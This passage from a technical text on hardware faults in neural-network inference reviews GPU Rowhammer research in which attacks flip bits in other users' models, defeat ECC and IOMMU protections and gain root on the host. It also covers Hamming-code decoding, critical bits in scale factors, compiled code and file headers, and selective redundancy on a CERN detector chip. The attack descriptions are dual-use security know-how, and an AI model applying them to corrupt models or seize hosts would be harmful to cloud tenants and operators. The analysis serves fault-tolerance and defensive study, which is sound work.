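The failure rates calculated so far assume that bits flip at random. On a shared GPU, one user's program can deliberately flip bits in another user's model through the Rowhammer effect. Error correction can repair or report flipped bits, and isolation can limit what they affect. Between 2025 and August 2026, researchers bypassed each of these defenses, and finally both at once, on the Nvidia RTX A6000, a popular workstation card.

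### One flip in another user's model

In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) demonstrated the first Rowhammer bit flips on a discrete graphics card. They tested an A6000 with 48 GB of GDDR6, a type of memory common on graphics and workstation cards. They searched four memory banks (independently operating sections of a chip) and found eight bits they could flip.

They then tried four of those flips on image classifiers that a second user was running on the same card with FP16 weights. Two of the flips landed on the highest exponent bit of a weight and two on a mantissa bit. The table shows one of each:

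| Network | Accuracy before | After a flip in the highest exponent bit | After a flip in a mantissa bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.7% | 0.10% | 56.7% |
| VGG16 | 72.2% | 0.08% | 72.2% |
| ResNet50 | 80.3% | 0.08% | 80.2% |
| DenseNet161 | 77.2% | 0.08% | 77.2% |
| InceptionV3 | 69.9% | 0.04% | 69.9% |

Random guessing among the 1,000 ImageNet classes would score 0.1%, so the networks did no better than chance after the exponent flip. Hong and colleagues had predicted this in 2019 by changing weights in software. The new result is that a real bit flip, caused by another user's program, has the same effect.

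Each figure is the worst of 50 attempts, each with a different weight placed on the weak bit, but the average relative loss passed 99% after only eight attempts. The same attack did little damage to FP32 weights because none of the eight flips fell on the highest exponent bit in that format. Lin and colleagues expected a longer search to find one that did.

The result depended on several conditions. ECC was off, as it is by default on these cards. The two users took turns on the GPU (time slicing), and their data lay in the same memory bank. The victim's software also reused freed memory in a predictable way.

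Nvidia responded in July 2025 by advising customers to switch on ECC, as TechRepublic's *NVIDIA Issues Advisory After Demo of First Rowhammer Attack on GPUs* reported. All eight flips were isolated single bits, which ECC can correct. On the A6000, ECC slowed machine-learning programs by 3% to 10% and used about 6% of the memory, or 3 GB. AMD's security bulletin *GPUHammer* (2025) also pointed customers to ECC. It lists AMD's products with GDDR6 memory but does not report flips on any of them.

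### From one model to the whole machine

Three studies published in April 2026 used bit flips to attack a different target, the GPU's page tables, which map each address in a program to a location in physical memory. If a flip changes one of these entries, the program may be able to read and write another user's memory. A bit in a page table can therefore be a single point of failure for the separation between users, just as a critical bit is for a model.

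| Study | Outcome | Works with host memory protection on? |
|---|---|---|
| GDDRHammer | Read and write access to all of the host computer's memory | No |
| GeForge | Full administrator ("root") control of the host | No |
| GPUBreach | Full administrator control of the host | Yes |

The protection in the last column is the IOMMU, hardware that restricts which parts of the host's memory a device such as a GPU can access. It is often off by default, according to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips*. GPUBreach bypassed it by using its control of GPU memory to exploit flaws in Nvidia's driver software, according to ThaiCERT's *GPUBreach Technique Exploits GPU Bit-Flips to Achieve Root-Level System Compromise* (2026). Those flaws were in effect latent faults that the flipped bit made reachable.

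The 2025 result came from only one card. In *GDDRHammer*, Hu, Brown and colleagues tested 25 GPUs and found that nearly all of the A6000s among them were vulnerable.

An attacker who controls the host does not need to find a critical bit, because they can read the weights, replace them or stop the program. Defences that make a model less sensitive to flips, such as quantization or the rotation method for language models, do not protect against such an attacker.

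ECC would still have stopped all three attacks, because they depended on single bit flips. Little is public about how cloud providers responded. heise online's *GPUBreach* reports that Google offered the researchers a $600 reward and that it sometimes pays $43,000 for a serious flaw in Chrome.

### Error correction with one, two and three flips

The usual form of ECC corrects any single bit flip in a block of memory and detects any two. The extended Hamming code, which protects four data bits with four check bits, does the same and is small enough to work through by hand.

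Take a 4-bit weight of −5, stored as 1011. Its bits go into positions 3, 5, 6 and 7 of an eight-bit block. The check bits in positions 1, 2 and 4 give each of these groups an even number of 1s:

- Group 1 contains positions 1, 3, 5 and 7.
- Group 2 contains positions 2, 3, 6 and 7.
- Group 4 contains positions 4, 5, 6 and 7.

The last check bit, in position 8, makes the number of 1s in the whole block even. The stored block is 01100110.

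Every position from 1 to 7 is the sum of the numbers of the groups that contain it. For example, position 6 belongs to groups 2 and 4. When one of these bits flips, the parity of its groups becomes odd, and the sum of their numbers is the position of the flipped bit.

| Positions flipped | Block as read | Odd groups | Number of 1s in the block | What the decoder does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 01100110 | None | Even | Nothing |
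| 6 | 01100010 | 2 and 4 | Odd | Flips position 6 back, which restores −5 |
| 3 and 6 | 01000010 | 1 and 4 | Even | Reports an error that it cannot correct |
| 3, 6 and 7 | 01000000 | 2 | Odd | Flips position 2, which gives 00000000 |

With two flips, the odd groups point to position 5, where the bit is correct. But a single flip would have made the total number of 1s odd. The total is even, so the decoder detects that more than one bit is wrong, although it can't identify which ones.

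Three flips make the total odd again, and the decoder treats them as one flip in position 2. It changes a fourth bit, which produces a valid block, and the error log records a successful correction. The program then reads a weight of 0 instead of −5.

A GPU uses the same principle on larger blocks. Nvidia has not published the A6000's error-correcting code, but Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, inferred from their tests that it adds one check byte to every 16 bytes of data. With eight check bits, a code of this type can detect every double flip in at most 120 data bits, but 16 bytes contain 128. Either the card fails to detect some double flips or its real layout differs slightly from the inferred one.

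### Why random flips rarely defeat the code

Without ECC, one bit flip is enough to make a weight wrong, but with ECC a silent error normally takes three flips in the same block, so the smallest cut set grows from one flip to three.

A model with 8 billion BF16 weights fills a billion 16-byte blocks. At the flip rate assumed earlier, 10⁻¹⁵ per bit per hour, the chance that a given bit flips within 30 days is 7.2 × 10⁻¹³. A block with its check byte has 136 bits, which form 9,180 pairs and about 410,000 groups of three. If flips are independent, the expected numbers of affected blocks in one server over 30 days are

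double flips: 10⁹ × 9,180 × (7.2 × 10⁻¹³)² ≈ 5 × 10⁻¹²

triple flips: 10⁹ × 410,000 × (7.2 × 10⁻¹³)³ ≈ 1.5 × 10⁻²²

ECC would therefore correct its one flip or so a year and practically never fail.

The H100s on the Delta supercomputer had 24 uncorrectable memory errors, far more than independent flips could explain. This suggests that most of the errors had a shared cause, such as a defective cell or one particle that disturbed several neighbouring bits. Rowhammer is another kind of shared cause. It raises the flip probability of many bits at once, and an attacker can sustain it for as long as they have access to the card.

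### GPUThor

The GPUThor tests produced far more flips than any earlier work on GPUs. With ECC off, Lin and colleagues searched four banks on each of four workstation cards and counted the 16-byte blocks with two flipped bits.

If n flips fall at random among M blocks, there are about n²/2 pairs of flips, and each pair has a 1 in M chance of sharing a block. The expected number of double flips is therefore about n²/2M:

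| Card | Flips in four banks | Blocks searched | Double flips expected | Double flips found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX A4000 | 18,200 | 17 million | 10 | 13 |
| RTX A4500 | 18,800 | 17 million | 10 | 15 |
| RTX A5000 | 94,400 | 17 million | 270 | 306 |
| RTX A6000 | 57,200 | 34 million | 49 | 53 |

*The expected numbers and the block counts are estimates derived from the published flip rates.*

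The estimates are close to the real counts. The small excess may arise because some banks are weaker than others, which concentrates the flips. Rowhammer flips thus seem to land almost independently, and enough of them can make ECC fail even if they don't cluster.

In the formula, the expected number of double flips grows with the square of the number of flips. The eight flips from 2025 would have produced about one double flip in a million such searches. A year later, the number of flips on the same model of card was about 7,000 times higher, so the expected number of double flips was about 50 million times higher.

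Lin and colleagues claim 500 to 23,500 times more bit flips than earlier attacks, but both figures compare the A5000, the most vulnerable card they tested, with earlier results from an A6000. Comparing A6000 results with each other gives roughly 150 to 7,200 times. The lower figure would be smaller still if the GPUThor comparison used Hu and colleagues' own count of 129 flips per bank instead of 95.

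On the A5000, two blocks contained three flips each, which ECC can "correct" to a wrong value. The formula n³/6M² predicts about 0.5 such blocks.

### The tests with ECC on

Lin and colleagues could enable ECC only on the A6000, which they had in their own laboratory. They rented the other three cards from a cloud provider that did not let customers enable ECC, so its customers could not have followed Nvidia's advice to enable it. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* says that attackers could take control of the host through all four cards with ECC enabled, but the tests support this only for the A6000.

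Four banks of that card produced 94 errors that ECC detected but could not correct, and one silent error. The silent error followed the pattern of the small example. Three bits flipped, and ECC changed a fourth while reporting a successful correction.

That single silent error was enough to take control of the host, even with the IOMMU on. Of the 94 detected errors, 26 were also suitable for an attack, because programs already running on the GPU can keep using the wrong data for up to 10 milliseconds after the hardware detects it. Attacks using these detected errors worked only with the IOMMU off. Finding usable errors took about four days, and the attacker was the only user of the card in these tests.

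Nobody has yet published a test in which one user damages another user's model on a card with ECC on. The likely effect of a silent error can be estimated, though. A 16-byte block holds eight FP16 weights, so 1 in 16 of its bits is a highest exponent bit. If the four wrong bits fall at random among the data, the chance of hitting at least one of these is

1 − (15/16)⁴ = 23%

Not every such bit flip would ruin the model. Regular checksums of the stored weights would reveal the wrong weight, although The Next Web describes it as one that nobody will find.

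### Which cards are vulnerable

| Type of memory | Cards with flips | Cards without flips |
|---|---|---|
| GDDR6 | RTX 3060, A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000 | RTX 3080 (laptop), A10, L4, L40, RTX workstation cards of the newer Ada generation |
| GDDR6X | None | RTX 4090 |
| HBM2 and HBM2e | None | A30, A100 |

*Results from GPUHammer, GeForge and GPUThor.*

The RTX 3060 result comes from the GeForge attack, which produced 1,171 bit flips on that card and 202 on an A6000, according to Tom's Hardware. The site adds that cards with GDDR7, the successor to GDDR6X, have also resisted these attacks so far.

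The largest language models mostly run on data-centre GPUs with HBM, memory stacked beside the processor, and none of these studies reports a bit flip in HBM. Lin and colleagues said in 2025 that the H100 was not affected, but they based this on its design. Its memory chips have built-in error correction, which probably hides single flips but could still fail if several bits flipped together.

The cards in the right-hand column have withstood particular attacks, but this doesn't show that they are immune. On most of them, the GPUThor tests covered only 1 GB of memory. Even the A6000 looked fairly resistant in 2025, when a search of about 30 hours found eight flips. The A100 also uses ECC that corrects one flip and detects two. Three flips in one block could get past it, but an attacker would first have to produce flips on an A100.

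### Isolation that works without detecting the error

Fault containment keeps a fault in one part of a system from affecting the rest. Some forms of it don't depend on detecting an error, so they can also limit the harm from silent errors.

The most direct defence is to give each user separate memory. Nvidia's Multi-Instance GPU feature divides a card's memory so that no two users have data in the same bank. Nvidia's confidential computing mode assigns the whole GPU to one customer. The GPUHammer study concludes that either arrangement would prevent its attack on another user's model, because the attacker's memory would no longer be close enough to the victim's.

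Time slicing does not provide this protection. Users take turns on the processor, but their data can stay in memory side by side. Software that keeps one user from reading another's memory does not prevent one physical row from disturbing another.

Lin and colleagues based their reasoning on the design of the two Nvidia features and left testing to later work. It is still unknown whether a user could corrupt page tables within their own share of a partitioned GPU and use that to break out of it.

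The IOMMU can keep a corrupted page table from giving access to the host's memory, but it doesn't protect the weights on the GPU. It stopped GDDRHammer and GeForge from reaching host memory but not GPUBreach, which went through the driver, a program that has legitimate access to the host.

### Containment after a detected error

Other measures start only when the hardware reports an error, so a silent error bypasses all of them.

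Nvidia's data-centre GPUs from the A100 onwards can respond to an uncorrectable memory error by stopping only the program that used the bad data, so other users' programs keep running. On the four workstation cards in the GPUThor tests, however, one such error ends every program on the GPU and makes it unusable until someone resets it.

A reset limits how long the fault lasts, because the weights have to be loaded again, which replaces any wrong ones. The card also swaps the weak row of memory for a spare. Each bank has eight spare rows, which is plenty for natural faults, but under GPUThor the A6000 had a ninth error in one bank within 18 hours. The card then reported a failure that would entitle its owner to a replacement.

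ECC has done its job when it detects a double flip, since no wrong answer reaches a user, but the service still stops. The share of time that a card is out of service depends on the average time between errors and the time each repair takes:

share of time lost = repair time / (time between errors + repair time)

The A6000 had an uncorrectable error after about 1.02 hours of attack on average. Lin and colleagues assume a repair time of 0.3 hours, based on measurements from the Delta supercomputer, so the card would be out of service for 0.3 / (1.02 + 0.3), or 23%, of the time. For the A5000, they estimate an error every 20 minutes, which would put the card out of service 47% of the time.

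An operator can keep the service running by sending requests to a working copy of the model on another machine. Users then lose only the answers in progress. The second copy must be on a different card because an error on one of these workstation cards stops everything running on it. The second copy also needs enough spare capacity to handle the extra requests.

A backup copy also has to be out of the attacker's reach. If the attacker disturbed two A6000s independently and each was down 23% of the time, both would be down at once for 0.23² of the time, or about 75 minutes a day. If one user can rent time on every card that holds a copy, the copies share a cause of failure. Keeping one copy on a card with no outside users would remove that shared cause.

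Switching between copies also depends on knowing which one is healthy. A server with a silently damaged weight still answers requests at normal speed, so a check that only tests whether it is running would miss the fault, and the server would keep receiving traffic.

### Advice after GPUThor

Nvidia published new guidance on 21 August 2026, four days before the GPUThor paper came out. According to a summary by OSG (2026), which coordinates shared computers for research, the advice has changed since 2025. Nvidia still recommends ECC, but together with the IOMMU, and no longer treats ECC as a complete defence. It advises customers who need more assurance to use data-centre products and review how they share GPUs. A driver update cannot fully solve the problem because the weakness is in the memory chips.

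The researchers would prefer error-correcting codes that can correct several flips, or memory that counts how often programs access each row and refreshes neighbouring rows before their bits flip. Both would require new hardware. The researchers plan to release their attack code on 15 November 2026, which will make it easier for operators to test their own cards and for others to misuse the method.

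Until then, the most useful warning may be the count of corrected errors, which ordinary monitoring software can read. At the assumed natural rate, a 48 GB card would correct one flip about every 108 days, whereas a GPUThor attack flips thousands of bits. An alarm set at ten corrections a day would rarely go off falsely unless the card had a defective cell. Lin and colleagues found that the counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors, so an operator who checked it only monthly could badly underestimate the attack.

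## Single faults outside the weight matrices

One bit flip can make a model fail even if all its weights are correct. To use the weights, the computer also reads scale factors, normalization parameters, program code and a file header, and many weights depend on each of these. Error-correcting memory protects these too, but most of the other defences described so far protect only the weights.

### Flipping every bit of a model file

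In *One Flip Away from Chaos*, Gongye and Fei (2024) flipped every bit in the file of a small INT8 network, one at a time. The network reads handwritten digits and runs on the DPU, an AI accelerator from AMD-Xilinx that Subaru uses in production cars. They loaded each damaged file onto a real board and tested it on 10,000 images. Some flips froze the board, and a second computer had to reset it through a relay.

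A bit flip counted as a single point of failure if it stopped the program (8.7% of all bits), froze the board (8.1%) or reduced the network's accuracy by at least a fifth (4.5%). These bits make up 21.3% of the file, although the abstract gives the figure as about 25%.

| Part of the file | Size in bytes | Share of bits that are critical |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and biases | 568 | 0.33% |
| Code for the three layers | 1,672 | 22–35% |
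| Configuration | 1,024 | 13% |
| Names of layers and file regions | 1,344 | 8% and 26% |
| Symbol table | 432 | 16% |
| File footer | 764 | 39% |

By these figures, only about 15 of the file's roughly 9,800 critical bits are in the weights and biases, so even perfect protection of the weights would leave nearly all of the critical bits unprotected.

The proportions would look very different in a large model, where weights fill almost the whole file. Gongye and Fei found similar proportions in a second network, but that one was only 10.1 KB. They also damaged the file before the program loaded it. A bit flip in a layer's name would probably have no effect if it happened after the program had looked up that name.

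Saving the same network in TorchScript, a PyTorch format for production servers, made about 40% of the bits critical. Flipping one of those bits nearly always stopped the program, and only 0.1% of bits caused a severe loss of accuracy. An operator would notice a stopped program, so the DPU's 4.5% may be more worrying, though it is much smaller.

### One scale factor for 4,096 weights

Suppose that 4,096 INT8 weights share one scale factor of 0.005, stored in FP32. This equals 1.28 × 2⁻⁸, so the exponent field holds 119, or 01110111. A flip in that field rescales all 4,096 weights at once:

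| Exponent bit flipped | Every weight is multiplied by | A weight stored as 3 | A weight stored as 127 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.015 | 0.635 |
| Highest (0 to 1) | 2¹²⁸ | 5.1 × 10³⁶ | 2.2 × 10³⁸ |
| Second (1 to 0) | 2⁻⁶⁴ | 8.1 × 10⁻²² | 3.4 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| Fifth (0 to 1) | 2⁸ | 3.84 | 163 |
| Lowest (1 to 0) | ½ | 0.0075 | 0.318 |

Flipping the top bit of one INT8 weight would change that weight by 0.64 and leave the other 4,095 unchanged. The second flip in the table reduces all 4,096 weights to nearly zero without changing any of the stored integers, so a checksum of those integers would still match.

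Some accelerators store scale factors as integers too. After adding up a layer's products, they divide the total by a scale factor to fit it back into 8 bits. In an example from Gongye and Fei, the scale factor is 134 (10000110), and flipping its top bit leaves 6 (00000110). The results are then about 22 times too large, so most end up at one of the two limits of the 8-bit range, and the digit network does no better than guessing.

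A repeat of the test on two larger classifiers with 8-bit weights flipped the top bit of one layer's scale factor at a time. In ResNet-18, more than half of these flips reduced ImageNet accuracy from 72.2% to 0.1%, the level of random guessing. In ResNet-50, 35% of the flips reduced accuracy to that level. Layers near the input were more sensitive. Layers with a skip connection around them were less sensitive, probably because the connection carries earlier activations past the damaged layer.

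Gongye and Fei call scale factors a weakness of almost all quantized models. The exceptions include some networks with one-bit weights, which can work without scale factors. The results support the claim that a single flip in a scale factor can be fatal, though they also show that many such flips are not.

Scale factors can be hard to find because they are not always stored with the model's data. The DPU file has no table of them, so Gongye and Fei compared pairs of files from networks with the same structure. The code was the same when the scale factors were the same, which showed that the compiler had written them into the instructions.

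### Normalization parameters

Batch normalization, a common step in image networks, rescales a layer's output one channel at a time:

output = γ × (z − μ) / √v + β

Here z is the layer's sum, and μ and v are the mean and variance recorded during training. Training also sets γ and β. Each channel has one γ, which multiplies the channel's value at every position in the image, so an error in it affects the whole channel.

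Gutiérrez-Zaballa, Basterretxea and Echanobe (2024), in *Evaluating Single Event Upsets in Deep Neural Networks for Semantic Segmentation*, tested a 31-million-parameter network that labels each pixel of a road scene as road, sky, vegetation and so on. They injected 155,000 single bit flips into its FP32 parameters and counted the pixels whose label changed. The most sensitive parameter was γ.

All the γ values in this network lie between 0.1 and 2, so the highest exponent bit is always 0. If it flips, the outcome depends on the original value:

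- A γ above 1 becomes NaN, which makes the whole output wrong.
- A γ of exactly 1 becomes infinity. The damage stops only if a negative weight in the next layer turns the result into minus infinity, which a ReLU then sets to zero.
- A γ of 0.1 becomes about 3.4 × 10³⁷. Dividing by √v, which is usually much less than 1, then tends to push the result past the largest FP32 value.

Because that bit is 0 in every undamaged γ, software could force it to 0 whenever it reads one, at no cost in storage.

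Biases in the last layer are also shared, since each of the six applies to one class at every pixel in the image. If the highest exponent bit of a bias flips, the network assigns that bias's class to every pixel if the bias is positive and to none if it is negative. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues calculated from the class frequencies that such a flip should change the labels of 37% of pixels on average, and they measured 34%.

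These results come from one network and ten test images. The evidence for language models is less direct, because the floating-point tables that made Gemma3-12B vulnerable to a single flip included other parameters as well as normalization weights.

### Networks compiled into programs

A framework such as PyTorch usually reads a description of the network and calls ready-made routines for each layer. A deep-learning compiler instead turns the network into machine code for a particular processor, so the network's structure becomes part of the program. *ObfusBFA* (2025) distinguishes attacks on code, including both compiled programs and the libraries they call, from the more common attacks on a model's parameters.

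*Compiled Models, Built-In Exploits* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023; presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025) tested 16 compiled networks by flipping bits in their code rather than their weights. A bit counted as critical if flipping it reduced a classifier to guessing without crashing it, or badly distorted an image generator's output. The programs had an average of 16,599 critical bits each, or about 2% of their code.

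One such flip left the weights correct but made a program write its results two bytes away from where they belonged. When the program read them back, it joined halves of neighbouring numbers, so a value of 0.69 was read as about 170 million. Another flip also left the weights correct but changed a comparison, so that every thread skipped the layer as if it had no work to do.

Quantization cut the number of critical code bits by about half in GoogLeNet and by 60% in DenseNet121, but nearly doubled it in ResNet50, from 8,091 to 15,846, because the quantized program needs more code.

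Chen and colleagues then carried out 45 real Rowhammer attacks on programs in ordinary DDR4 memory, without using the victims' weights. Of the successful attacks, 71.1% needed one flip and 95.6% needed at most three. The need for extra flips in some attacks is weak evidence of resilience, because the attacker, not knowing the weights, sometimes guessed wrong about which bits were critical.

### The same critical bits in different models

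The guesses were usually right because many critical bits recur. Chen and colleagues use the name "superbits" for bits that are critical at the same position in programs with the same structure but different weights. They compiled GoogLeNet three times, after training it on three different sets of images. Each program had about 23,000 critical bits among its 903,408 bits of code, and 12,422 of them were critical in all three. If the positions had been unrelated, the expected overlap would have been

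903,408 × (23,000 / 903,408)³ ≈ 15 bits

Training changes the weights, but the compiler produces much the same instructions each time. A bit flip that makes the program skip a layer is harmful whatever the layer's weights are.

This can undermine redundancy. An operator might train three networks of the same structure on different data and take a majority vote, expecting them to have different weaknesses. If the same compiler built all three, an attacker who found a critical bit in one would have a good chance of disabling the other two by flipping the bit at the same position. A particle strike hits only one copy, so the other two can still outvote it. Identical code therefore creates a risk of common-cause failure mainly from deliberate attacks and from errors that enter before the code is copied, such as a compiler fault. Building the backup with a different compiler or structure should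 reduce the overlap, although Chen and colleagues did not test this as a defence.

Networks with different structures can share code. In *Yes, One-Bit-Flip Matters!*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied OpenBLAS, a library of matrix routines that several frameworks use to run models on a CPU. In machine code, the instructions "jump if equal" and "jump if not equal" differ by one bit. Flipping that bit at a suitable point in the library reduced LeNet, VGG-16, ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 to guessing, and the same bits were almost equally effective against different models.

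The operating system normally keeps one copy of such a library in memory for all the programs that use it, so a single fault can make two unrelated models on the same machine fail together. Reloading the weights would not help, since the damaged library stays in memory until the machine restarts. Giving each program its own copy of the routines would remove this dependence but make the files larger. Li and colleagues point out that existing defences generally work at the level of the model and do not check the code underneath it.

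### File headers

A model file usually begins with a header that gives the loading program the names, sizes and number formats of the tables that follow. In the TorchScript file that Gongye and Fei tested, 89% of the bits in the 1,428-byte header were critical, and flipping them stopped the program.

The evidence for GGUF, a format that packs a language model into one file, is weaker. In an unreviewed preprint, *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?*, Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025) report that flips in the header or metadata left the model unable to run, with an accuracy of zero. Their description of the experiment mentions units of 500 flips, so it is unclear whether one flip was enough. A single flip in a critical field, such as the size of a table, could plausibly have this effect, but the TorchScript test is better evidence that one flip in a header can be fatal.

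A damaged header often causes no trouble until someone loads the file. A server that loaded the model before the damage occurred can keep answering requests from its copy in memory. The fault stays latent until an operator reloads the model, perhaps to repair something else. If every server loads the same file, none of them can restart.

### What belongs on the fault list

An analysis of single faults therefore has to cover everything the computer reads to run the model, including the libraries and the code that loads the file. The weights may still account for most of the risk from random faults. If about half the weights in an FP32 ResNet50 have one critical bit each, the weights contain roughly 12 million critical bits, compared with 8,091 in the compiled code.

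For the quantized version, the order probably reverses, with more critical bits in the code than in the weights. Its 23.5 million INT8 weights contain 188 million bits. If one in four million were critical, as estimated earlier for OPT-125M, the weights would have about 47 critical bits, compared with 15,846 in the code. The comparison is rough because the OPT-125M estimate is for a language model and uses a different failure criterion, but the estimate would have to be too low by a factor of more than 300 to change the order.

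For critical applications, Gongye and Fei recommend keeping three copies of everything. Where that costs too much, they suggest error-correcting memory and an additional code for each four-byte block of the model file, with extra hardware to process it. They also recommend testing the driver and the application on deliberately corrupted files, so that a bad file produces an error message instead of freezing the machine.

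They worry that checksums for the whole file would be expensive, because weights and biases make up only about 9% of it. That is a fair concern for a 5.8 KB network, but larger models have the opposite proportions:

| Shared item | Size | Size of the weights that depend on it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 scale factor for 4,096 INT8 weights | 4 bytes | 4,096 bytes | 0.1% |
| Compiled code of ResNet50 | 39 KB | 94 MB in FP32 | 0.04% |

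Keeping two spare copies of every scale factor would increase weight storage by about 0.2%. A program could check the code in memory against a stored checksum every few seconds with little overhead. It has to read the copy in memory because the file on disk may be correct even when the copy in memory is corrupted. The checking program is also vulnerable to bit flips and should run separately from the model it checks.

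## Redundant weights in a particle detector chip

Spare copies need little memory when they protect only a few bytes, such as a scale factor or a super weight. The ECON-T chip, built for the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, keeps spare copies of a whole neural network, which operates in radiation that routinely flips bits. The network has about 2,000 six-bit weights, few enough for researchers to flip every bit in turn.

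### A network that compresses sensor data

The chip is part of a new particle detector for the CMS experiment. The detector has more than six million channels, and each sensor module produces 48 energy readings 40 million times a second, which is more than the data links can carry. *A reconfigurable neural network ASIC for detector front-end data compression* (Di Guglielmo, Fahim and colleagues, 2021) describes a two-layer network that compresses each set of readings into 48 to 144 bits. The network is one of several compression methods on the chip, so physicists can also run the detector without it.

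The network accepts new readings every 25 nanoseconds and replaces its activations just as often, so an error in an activation affects the output for only one set of readings. An error in a weight lasts until the next reload. *FKeras* (Weng, Meza and colleagues, 2024) gives the interval between reloads as four hours, during which the chip processes about 576 billion sets of readings. The paper therefore treats the weights as the only data at risk.

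### Flipping all 12,720 bits

Weng and colleagues tested a version with 2,120 weights, or 12,720 bits. The 2021 design has 2,288 parameters, but the tested version has smaller filters and its total leaves out the biases. They flipped one bit at a time and ran the damaged network on 20,000 inputs for each flip, 254 million runs in total. At 25 nanoseconds per run, the chip itself could do this in about six seconds and could test all 81 million possible pairs of bits in about half a day. Ruospo, Gavarini and colleagues point out in *Assessing Convolutional Neural Networks Reliability through Statistical Fault Injections* that exhaustive testing is impractical for most modern hardware.

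To measure error, the study decompresses the output and compares it with the original readings. The error is the amount of misplaced energy multiplied by the distance it would have to move to match them. The average error without faults is 1.10. A bit counts as sensitive if flipping it raises that average at all, and 8,080 bits (63.5%) are sensitive.

That is a far stricter criterion than a 10% loss. The changes in error from all 12,720 flips add up to 57.37, so the average flip changes the error by 0.0045, or 0.4% of its normal value. A 10% increase is a change of 0.11, so at most 57.37 / 0.11 = 521 bits could each cause one. At most 4% of the bits are therefore critical in the sense used for the image classifiers.

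The damage is so mild because the number format limits how much a bit flip can change a weight. The six bits of a weight represent −2, 1, ½, ¼, ⅛ and 1/16, so no flip can change it by more than 2. For example, flipping the top bit of 0.3125, stored as 000101, gives −1.6875. Top bits still account for 71% of the summed damage.

### Predicting the sensitive bits

Testing larger networks requires a way to find sensitive bits without flipping every bit. Like Galil and colleagues, Weng and colleagues use the curvature of the loss. They start from the full Hessian, a table with an entry for every pair of weights, because the harm from changing two weights together can differ from the sum of the harms from changing each alone. The table has 4.5 million entries for 2,120 weights and would have 6.4 × 10¹⁹ for eight billion.

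The tool avoids building the table by calculating only the few directions in which the loss curves most. A direction v (an eigenvector) is a fixed recipe for changing all the weights at once, and its eigenvalue λ is the curvature along it. With θ as the row of weights, the scores are

score = λ₁(v₁·θ)v₁ + λ₂(v₂·θ)v₂ + …

where v·θ means multiplying the two rows number by number and adding the results.

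For example, a network might have two weights, 0.5 and −0.25, and one important direction, (0.8, 0.6), with a curvature of 10. Then v·θ is 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.25. The first weight scores 10 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 2.0 and the second scores 1.5, so the first ranks higher. The tool lists the top bits of all the weights in order of score, then all the second bits, and so on down to the lowest.

To judge the ranking, the study compares it with the damage measured by flipping each bit. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation:

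| Ranking method | All bits | Top bits only |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.00 | −0.01 |
| Bit position alone | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| Gradient | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Hessian | 0.61 | 0.75 |

Across all the bits, ranking by the Hessian is hardly better than putting high bits first. It is more useful for choosing among the top bits, but the size of that advantage is uncertain because the correlation is 0.51 in the study's text and 0.75 in its chart. An engineer would have to go through about 18% of the list to catch the most damaging 1% of the sensitive bits, so the Hessian ranking is good enough for deciding what to test first but can't replace the tests.

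BinFI, an earlier tool, skips tests by assuming that a higher bit is always more dangerous, and it missed 676 of the 8,080 sensitive bits (8%, though the study says 5%). Kastner Lab's *PrioriFI @ ASPLOS'26* (2026), a post from the same research group, reports many exceptions to this rule. A ReLU can cause one. If a top-bit flip makes a sum strongly negative, the ReLU turns it into zero, which does little harm if the correct value was already close to zero. Flipping the next bit of the same weight could make the sum large and positive, and the ReLU would pass that value on.

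### What selective protection saves

The usual protection for such a chip is triple modular redundancy, which stores three copies of every bit and takes the majority value. It adds 200% to the storage. Making spare copies of only the 8,080 sensitive bits would add 127%.

Weng and colleagues tested this choice with 14,000 trials of 960 random flips each. With the sensitive bits protected, no trial produced an error. About 350 flips per trial still landed on unprotected bits, so bits that were harmless when flipped alone also caused no errors when flipped together in these trials. In fault-tree terms, the trials revealed no cut set consisting only of such bits. However, the simulation assumed perfect protection, since protected bits could not flip.

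The storage saved depends heavily on the failure criterion. Storing three copies of only the top bit of each weight would add 33% to the storage and remove 71% of the summed damage. Under a 10% criterion, at most 521 bits would need spare copies, which would add 8% to the storage.

A larger network might need proportionally less protection:

| Version of the network | Weight bits | Sensitive | Bits stored with three copies of the sensitive ones |
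|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10,240 | 100% | 30,720 |
| Medium | 12,720 | 63.5% | 28,880 |
| Large | 61,344 | 6.55% | about 69,400 |

*The last column is a calculation from the study's figures.*

The large version is also more accurate, with an error of 0.81, but it needs more than twice the storage of the medium one even after the saving on copies. Weng and colleagues conclude that larger networks have a smaller share of sensitive bits. Three examples are weak evidence, particularly as the networks also differ in number format and layer type. The study's own image classifier is a counterexample, with 83% of its 459,520 weight bits sensitive, although there a bit counted as sensitive if it caused even one more image to be misclassified, which is a different criterion.

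Another approach is to make the weights less sensitive to faults. *Reliable edge machine learning hardware for scientific applications* (2024) reports that ECON-T networks benefit when training settles in a wide, flat region of the loss.

Another reason to protect every bit in ECON-T is that the sensitive bits may change when physicists load new weights to suit a different part of the detector or a change in the beam. The spare registers are part of the silicon, so the designers could not move them afterwards. A rule such as "copy every top bit" would suit new weights better than a list of individual bits chosen for the old ones.

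### The arithmetic of a majority vote

Suppose that each copy of a bit flips with probability q, independently of the others. The vote gives the wrong value if exactly two copies flip, which can happen in three ways, or if all three do:

3q²(1 − q) + q³ = 3q² − 2q³

For q = 10⁻⁶, this is about 3 × 10⁻¹². A single copy of 12,000 bits has a 1.2% chance of containing at least one wrong bit. With voting, the chance falls to 12,000 × 3 × 10⁻¹², or about 4 × 10⁻⁸. (Voting helps only while q is below one half. Above that, the majority is more likely to be wrong than a single copy.)

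The real value of q depends on how long the copies sit in the radiation. Weng and colleagues assume one flip every 15 seconds, which gives the 960 flips in four hours used in their trials. Later measurements imply far fewer. Bergamin, Ceresa and colleagues (2025), in *ECON-T and ECON-D*, designed for at most 3 × 10⁶ high-energy particles per square centimetre per second, whereas the earlier study assumed 10⁸. In proton beams, they found that each register bit presents an effective target of 2.0 to 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ square centimetres. Multiplying the two gives the flip rate:

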